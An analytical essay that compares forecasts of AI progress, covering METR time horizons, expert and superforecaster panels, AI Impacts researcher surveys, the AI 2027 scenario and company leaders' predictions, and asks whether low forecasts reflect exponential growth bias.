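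On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. Cotra thought the trend might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

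Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called it "much too conservative", because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That model had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor.

That measurement was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and so included the roughly 6.5 hours that the old trend implied for that date. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. METR thought 19 of the software engineering tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time but only four reliably. Cotra also mentioned agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though these had unusually precise specifications.

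Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 would require a doubling about every three and a half months, very close to the rate METR reported in November. But she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure such a horizon, so nobody may ever be able to score either forecast properly.

She also questioned whether the measure would still mean much. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split up, and a year-long one nearly always can. If long projects are only bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might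 take two months.

### The expert panel's forecasts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question about the 80% horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting figure of 1.5 hours and median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

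On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and only 18 minutes below the experts' median.

The next table shows whether neglect of compounding could explain these forecasts. The calculation for Cotra starts in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and the one for the panel starts when the survey opened. The last two rows assume the 3.6-month doubling time, first with compounding and then with the same number of hours added every 3.6 months.

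| | Cotra (50% success) | Panel's experts (80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Months until the end of 2026 | 13 | 8.4 |
| Median forecast | 24 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling time implied by the forecast | 5.7 months | 7.1 months |
| Faster growth, compounded | 61 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Faster growth, not compounded | 23 hours | 5 hours |

The growth rate the panel assumed must account for much of the gap. An expert who knew that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months but ignored compounding would have answered five hours, well above the panel's median. That median matches the seven-month doubling time that METR had published a year earlier. At that pace, compounding hardly matters over so short a period, since doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours and adding 1.5 hours every seven months gives 3.3.

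Cotra's 24 hours is almost the same as the uncompounded figure in the last row, but her explanation shows that she did compound. She calculated that slightly less than two doublings from five hours would give slightly less than 20 hours. Someone who ignored compounding would have added five hours twice and reached only 15. She compounded correctly but used a growth rate that was too low.

The panel's forecasts for later years suggest damping. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030. If horizons kept doubling at the rate the experts expected for 2026, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027. Even if horizons grew by the same number of hours each month, a model would get there in September 2028. The experts' answer implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about three years.

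The superforecasters' answer, 2028, is harder to interpret because it fits both a moderate slowdown and linear growth. The public's answer, 2037, is much later than either calculation gives. Medians from two separate questions may not describe any one person's view. Some experts may also have allowed for the chance that METR would stop updating the measure.

### When the growth rate itself changes

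Forecasts that extrapolate a trend by formula can go wrong in the same way. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that models' time horizon when answering without written reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes by September 2026. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly saturated the tasks, but even the low end of the wider uncertainty range, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

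Some forecasts of faster growth in 2025 were too early. ryan_greenblatt thought a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks and learn from their successes, might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The *AI 2027* scenario included a line that reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes.

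ryan_greenblatt then concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than in the past but had involved no very large jumps. His doubling time of 135 days, applied to GPT-5's result, gives about six hours for February 2026, half of METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6. A careful revision of the growth rate had fallen behind again within six months, or at least seemed to have, given the width of METR's interval.

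Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. A forecaster who moved to the faster trend would have been right about METR's tasks but might have been wrong to apply it to other work.

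### The argument that growth was about to slow

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania preprint that the Foundation for American Innovation criticised, used METR's data. In February 2026 it fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year peaks, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried such a curve but placed the inflection far in the future.

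The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap overstates the S-curve's advantage, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. If horizons are measured in minutes, predicting ten minutes for a model with a one-minute horizon is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 81 to the total squared error. Predicting 176 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon is wrong by only 10% but adds 256. The latest few models therefore largely determined the S-curve's shape, and six years of earlier growth had little influence on it.

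A logistic curve also implies a specific ceiling, because it levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. By tdo's figures, the leading models around June 2025 were OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. A curve with its inflection point near those values must level off at between three and four hours.

Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, had already exceeded that limit with a horizon of about five hours. The whole 95% interval for Opus 4.6 lies above four hours. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so the later results are not perfectly comparable. But by May the best 80% horizon had passed three hours, and a model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon.

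Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to rule out. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason. They proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered starts can grow roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then level off. They estimated that the language-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

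The evidence since July favours continued growth. METR's November update reports a doubling time half as long as the original, with no levelling off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that capabilities inside the company had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

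Adding a third S-curve could make the two-part model fit these results. Ge and colleagues said that growth would level off unless there was another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and that their data could not show whether one was coming. Any continued growth could then count as evidence of a breakthrough. Their explanation of why past growth looked exponential may still be right, but it is of little use for predicting dates unless someone can predict when the next breakthrough will come. They did not intend their model as a firm forecast, and they described continued exponential growth as plausible.

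### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam accepts that the forecasts have often been accurate about benchmarks. To show how far they overstate what AI can do in real research, he compares them with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He uses an 80% success rate throughout.

METR has not tested every model, so Naam includes time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's broad index. He calculates how many times longer the predicted horizons are than the companies' own.

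| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Index estimate for the company's own model | 33× | 41× |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111× | 114× |
| Index estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133× | 177× |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last pair of ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

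The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models.

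In its November update, METR also found that models were weaker on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

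METR had warned that horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a 33-fold gap is well within that range. Much of Naam's criticism therefore applies to how people use METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had earlier described people sharing the chart on social media to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### Objections to the comparison

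Naam lists three objections to his argument: Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The first objection is partly right about Naam's largest ratios. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by 1 September, about a quarter of the 26.7 hours in Naam's index estimate. Using 6.5 hours would reduce his ratios from 133 and 177 to about 32 and 43. Those are close to the ratios he found by matching each company's data to its own model, which suggests that the smaller ratios are more reliable, though they still leave a very large gap.

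Anthropic's lead could likewise explain only the larger ratios, because comparing OpenAI's model on a benchmark with the same model in OpenAI's offices does not depend on what Anthropic has. Some evidence suggests that the companies differ, though. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, while METR found considerable acceleration at Anthropic for the same month. Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticised its redactions in METR's assessment.

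Impossible tasks could matter much more, especially at 80% success. METR's tasks all have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix with the information provided. If 15% of tasks were like this, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. For a model with GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. If 20% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete every possible task to reach 80%.

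OpenAI's figures are consistent with such an effect. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, that ratio was 5.5. Ambiguous instructions or unreliability could also produce the higher ratio, and an employer would care about those failures. Whatever the cause, Naam's ratios would probably be smaller at 50% success. If the index estimates followed GPT-5's curve, OpenAI's ratio would fall from 33 to about 17.

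The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap for long-range forecasts. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would stay about 18 months behind the benchmark. If they grow more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay will keep growing. But his evidence for slower growth covers just four months at one company, and at METR's rate a horizon would only slightly more than double in that time. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

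## Predicted dates from surveys, scenarios and company leaders

Unlike time horizons, most AI milestones have no measured trend to extend. To predict when AI will fold laundry or prove a famous theorem, a forecaster has to guess both how much progress the milestone requires and how fast AI is improving. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest record of such guesses, from its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

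### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues to take its surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 authors from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which was extended to six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on a random selection of the questions.

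The last two columns of the table show the year by which respondents as a group thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

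The predicted date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also recruited researchers from four more publication venues, but this does not seem to have caused the shift.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The predicted date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. If researchers had decided that all progress would speed up by the same proportion, a task they had expected in 2032 would have moved to about 2029. They seem to have changed their minds about the distant goal without working out what that implied for the steps toward it.

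### How the milestones turned out

In a June 2023 essay for Asterisk, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts. By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median researcher expected, while six others had come late or were overdue. He concluded that the researchers got the overall pace "just right".

The table in his essay actually contains at least seven late milestones. AI learned to sort very long lists and to answer simple factual questions a year after the predicted dates. It had not yet met the survey's standards for phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, or folding laundry. The number of early milestones is uncertain too. One table lists AI as able to transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022 and build a 3D model from a video by 2021. A later table lists neither as achieved, which would leave only four early milestones.

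The count also depends on how the researchers' answers are combined. Alexander used the median answer, which was that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged it had done so. Grace and her colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities and got 2026, which would mean AI reached the milestone three years early.

The essay was written in mid-2023, when a milestone predicted for 2026 could be early but not yet late. All six early milestones were predicted for 2026. Nine others predicted for that year were still unmet, so the balance between early and late milestones could shift either way once someone grades those nine.

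The 2016 researchers' errors differed by type of task. Most of the milestones reached earlier than predicted involved language or programming, and most of the overdue ones involved games or physical work. Neglect of compounding would push all the predicted dates later, so these researchers seem to have misjudged which abilities would improve fastest rather than consistently underestimated progress.

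The 2022 survey looks much worse, partly because no forecast could have proved too early as of 2023. The earliest date the researchers had predicted for any milestone was 2024. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than predicted and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, including a poker program's victory over top players in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about things AI could already do.

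Even so, the forecasts were too cautious. Without those three, at least five of the other 29 milestones were still surprises, while well-calibrated forecasters would expect at most about three, however long one waited. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine early milestones, so the errors were not independent. It came out three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those five milestones to take between four and ten years.

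Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of calculating a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but feasible may say "six years" whether the year is 2016 or 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, the result expected if researchers were predicting fixed dates and had no new information, and a six-year shift, the result expected if they always named the same number of years.

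### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. Survey respondents estimated when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal and, in later surveys, also when it would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

| Survey | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorem worthy of a top journal | 2066 |
| 2022 | Theorem worthy of a top journal | 2037 |
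| 2023 | Theorem worthy of a top journal | 2045 |
| 2023 | Famous open problem | 2050 |
| 2024 | Famous open problem | About 2054 |

The first two dates are medians from Alexander's essay, and the 2023 dates come from averaged probabilities, so the smaller shifts may not mean much. The last figure is from the December 2024 survey, as reported by Todd. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises that survey as showing that advanced AI will generally come "sooner than we thought", but that was not true for this question.

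AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The 2024 respondents had expected to wait about 30 years, but it took less than two. The proof would also be worthy of any top journal, so AI reached the older milestone about 40 years earlier than predicted in 2016.

A median date shows little about how surprised the forecasters should be, though, because it leaves out how much probability they put on earlier years. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave more useful answers, in the form of probabilities by a given year. In 2025 its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* puts the figure for 2040 at 60%. An outcome with a 10% chance is surprising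 but does not discredit a forecaster. The experts also disagreed widely, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Todd, who put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%, says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

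Older predictions about AI and mathematics often had no date, which makes them easier to disown or replace than dated forecasts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have treated AI solving Millennium Prize problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They predicted an order of events, with the warning signs coming well before any AI takeover. Aaronson complains that when such a sign appears, people often deny that they ever doubted it and name a new one.

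### How the question changes the date

The surveys use two types of question about dates. Half the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half are shown three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each. A consistent person's answers would imply the same expectations with either type of question.

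In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years saw an even chance of machines doing every task within 17 years. Those asked to name probabilities saw an even chance within 34 years, although AI Impacts had assigned people to the two groups at random. Perhaps the mention of 50 years in the question about probabilities made a long wait seem more reasonable. Naming probabilities had also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. Grace and her colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

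Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet in the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was almost 70 years later. The two questions differ in other ways that might explain part of the gap. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

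The way survey answers are analysed adds further uncertainty to the predicted dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that producing a headline date involves fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose half of a group gives a median of 10 years for a milestone and the other half gives 100, and each person thinks the yearly chance of it arriving stays constant until it does. The average of their medians is 55 years, but the average of their probabilities reaches 50% after 26 years.

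People who calculated a date from a trend, with or without compounding, would give much the same answer to each version of the question. A gap of 17 years between the answers to two equivalent questions, or of almost 70 years between the answers to two similar ones, suggests that many respondents were not extending any particular trend. That makes exponential growth bias hard to find in their answers. Researchers' forecasts also varied with where they had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

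### The expert panel's date for general AI

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast when most of the panel's members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as that professional.

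The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median of 2047. The experts' two figures together imply only a 40% chance by 2050, though newspapers would probably report their answer as "AGI by 2050". The chance would reach 50% around 2057, if one can combine the medians of two separate questions.

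This definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, so general AI should arrive before machines that can do every task more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's date is later than the 2047 that researchers gave for the harder goal in 2023. Different experts took part, and waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could add years. This inconsistency is another reason not to treat such dates as precise.

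Forecasts on public platforms have been less stable. On a Metaculus question about a weaker form of general AI, the predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years and fell sharply again in April 2022. Alexander could not identify a reason for the rise. He notes that if the later forecast was right, the one three years earlier was off by 25 years.

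### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Most of the researchers' surprises came from expecting too little progress. But in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. Their scenario runs month by month from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2027, the year they considered most likely. It includes many numerical predictions for specific dates, so they could check its early part within a year.

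In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, compared the 2025 predictions with what had happened. It estimated a pace of progress for each quantity. For example, if a quantity took nine months to rise as much as the scenario predicted for six months, its pace was about 67%. Overall, the project estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 the estimate rose to about 75% with more data.

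The figure depends on the averaging method. The project preferred to combine results by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the project considered less informative. AI's contribution to software research appeared to be behind the scenario, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The scenario's starting point was therefore too high, whereas several low forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores started from outdated figures that were too low.

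The scenario's published curve for the best-known measure, the 80% time horizon, contained a graphing error that made it rise faster than the project's model implied. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the published curve but 104% as fast as the corrected one, so the model was nearly on schedule even though the graph made it look much too aggressive.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would take place between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, the project's researchers thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay these events further. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2029 for the full automation of coding, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

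### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

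Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which matches 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 is 1.74). In the scenario, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such an acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

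They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. It gave a later date when they also required a slow start in May.

The similarity of these answers is less reassuring than it looks because some of the methods rely on the same information about Anthropic, and METR's estimate is imprecise. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, so with the same 80% share, AI's contribution could be anything from 1.2 to 2.4 times. That share is itself a guess. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and acknowledged that it might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main conclusion.

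If they are right, the 2016 survey was even further off on AI research than on mathematics. Respondents expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. They expected machines to replace surgeons within 31 to 46 years.

The group's scenario predicted progress that was too fast for 2025, and its model then predicted progress that was too slow for late 2026. The forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier as they learned more about the growth rate. People who neglect compounding or habitually damp a trend would instead have to keep raising their forecasts.

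### Claims by company leaders

Company leaders usually make their predictions in interviews and blog posts, where they rarely give probabilities or say exactly what would make the predictions correct. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In March Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

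AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists both predictions as missed, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By September 2026, this small independent tracker had settled five of its 11 forecasts and judged only one correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

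The tracker deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, so its score of one in five may understate how accurate predictions are in general. One of the failed predictions, that AI would replace radiologists, came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, not a company leader. Some verdicts also depend on interpretation. Amodei's prediction could refer to the code written at Anthropic or to all the code in the world, and AI might write 90% of one much sooner than 90% of the other. Altman said only that agents might join the workforce, so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved him wrong.

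When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years. It is too early to judge that forecast, the most important one the leaders have made. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

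### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb was that what the leaders expected in six months would happen in six to 18 months. He rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

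The evidence for the first three groups comes largely from the expert panel. Todd looked at time horizons, revenue, two benchmarks and the share of work tasks done with AI's help, all areas in which AI was advancing quickly. Most forecasters expected the share of tasks to be 4% at the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. If he had given those forecasts as much weight as the benchmarks, the cautious groups would have looked better.

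Nobody asked the company leaders the same questions. Todd judged them by their general public statements, and his favourable verdict depends on measuring error in years. A prediction that comes true after 18 months instead of six is only a year late, which is minor next to an error of nearly three decades about mathematics. But it also took three times as long as predicted, a worse result than *AI 2027*'s, and AI Forecast Ledger would record it as a miss. The leaders therefore rank near the top by years of error but near the bottom by the number of predictions that came true on time.

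How superforecasters and experts compare is also less clear than Todd's summary suggests. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected both general AI and eight-hour time horizons two or three years earlier than experts. The experts' AI forecasts had been more accurate in the 2022 tournament, but perhaps only because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general.

Todd's broader finding, that most forecasters expected too little progress in AI's abilities, does not depend on the exact order. Experts, superforecasters and the public answered the same panel questions, and all three groups underestimated time horizons by far more than their forecasts differed from one another.

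## What forecasters' stated reasons show about the cause

A low forecast rarely shows how the forecaster arrived at it, but some forecasters write down their reasons or later explain what went wrong. The table lists six possible causes of low forecasts, each with an invented example of a forecaster's reasoning.

| Cause | Example of the reasoning | Exponential growth bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of compounding | Revenue rose by $3 billion last year, so it will rise by $15 billion in five years | Yes |
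| Misreading the scale | A rise from 2% to 4% is hardly any progress | Yes, at low scores |
| Expecting a slowdown | Developers have already made the easy gains | No |
| Ignoring the trend | These problems look very hard, so I will say 40% | No |
| Outdated starting figure | Revenue will triple from last summer's level | No |
| Doubt about reporting | Companies will not publish high scores for hacking | No |

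Only two of the causes, neglecting compounding and misreading low scores, are exponential growth bias, because in both the forecaster treats growth as additive. The other causes can make a forecast just as low, but teaching the forecaster how compounding works would not correct it.

### Reasons given in the 2025 survey

Few respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts. Epoch AI read the explanations of those who did, including 33 of the 317 people who forecast revenue.

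On Cybench, the hacking benchmark where the median forecast was much too low, some respondents had not used the past trend. They wrote that the tasks seemed hard but did not explain how they got from this to a particular number. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Someone who believed this could judge the models' abilities correctly and still forecast a low published record.

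On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. This was reasonable. OpenAI had announced a score of 72% for o3, and at that level a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% still rises at about four fifths of its maximum speed. By 88%, the median forecast, it has slowed to about two fifths. These respondents had thought about the shape of the curve, which people who ignore compounding do not do.

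On revenue, many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Misunderstanding the question probably mattered less than these low growth assumptions. Only two of the 33 explanations clearly referred to total revenue for the year instead of the annualised figure, though 22 were too vague to tell which was meant.

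Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent put the chance at 30%, and the rating did rise. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. Respondents had no series of past scores to extend, so neglect of compounding is unlikely to explain their low forecast.

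The same respondents overestimated growth in public concern. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents expected this share to reach 2% by the end of 2025, which would have taken more than two doublings, but it reached only about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many of them chose a small round number.

### Forecasters' explanations of their own errors

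One of the two main reasons Todd gives for why his forecasts from 2025 were too low is that he often split the difference between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. Suppose a quantity will grow fourfold in two years on the slow trend and sixteenfold on the fast one. A forecast of eightfold growth will be off by one doubling whichever trend holds, while a forecast based on the wrong trend will be off by two. Todd was hedging between growth rates, which is not exponential growth bias.

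His other mistake was exponential growth bias in the strict sense. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark like a rise from 10% to 12%, instead of like a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

However, misreading the scale does not explain Todd's largest benchmark error. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the best FrontierMath score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or about two percentage points a month. Todd joined the panel that August and forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Adding two points a month for 16 months would have given 61%, or 51% from the panel's baseline of 19%. Even a forecast that ignored compounding would therefore have been higher than his. He describes his panel forecasts as rushed, which may be a better explanation.

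Todd also says he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. In experiments reported in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, Ostinelli and Luna (2024) found a general bias of this kind, in which people underestimate how much unexpected events can speed up a trend, compared with how much such events can slow it down. Someone with this bias could calculate compound growth correctly and still be surprised by a year like 2026.

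Other forecasters' explanations also concern the growth rate. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), ryan_greenblatt explains why, in 2026, he moved his forecasts to earlier dates. Two models released in late 2025 had beaten his expectations. He did not consider this strong evidence by itself, because some models will always be better than expected. But after he had taken those two models into account, Anthropic's next model beat his expectations again.

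Cotra's 2020 report gave a range of dates for transformative AI centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considered about twenty years too late. Her model calculated compound growth with a formula, so the late dates came from its assumptions, mainly her expectation that algorithms would improve slowly.

### What the expert panel wrote

The Forecasting Research Institute analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from its panel. On FrontierMath, experts on both sides cited the S-curve. One who expected high scores wrote that gains would grow as scores approached 50%. Many who expected low scores thought the fastest progress was over and the curve was about to flatten. The best score at the time was 29%, and a logistic curve rises fastest at half its maximum, so anyone who thought that point had passed was assuming a ceiling below 58%.

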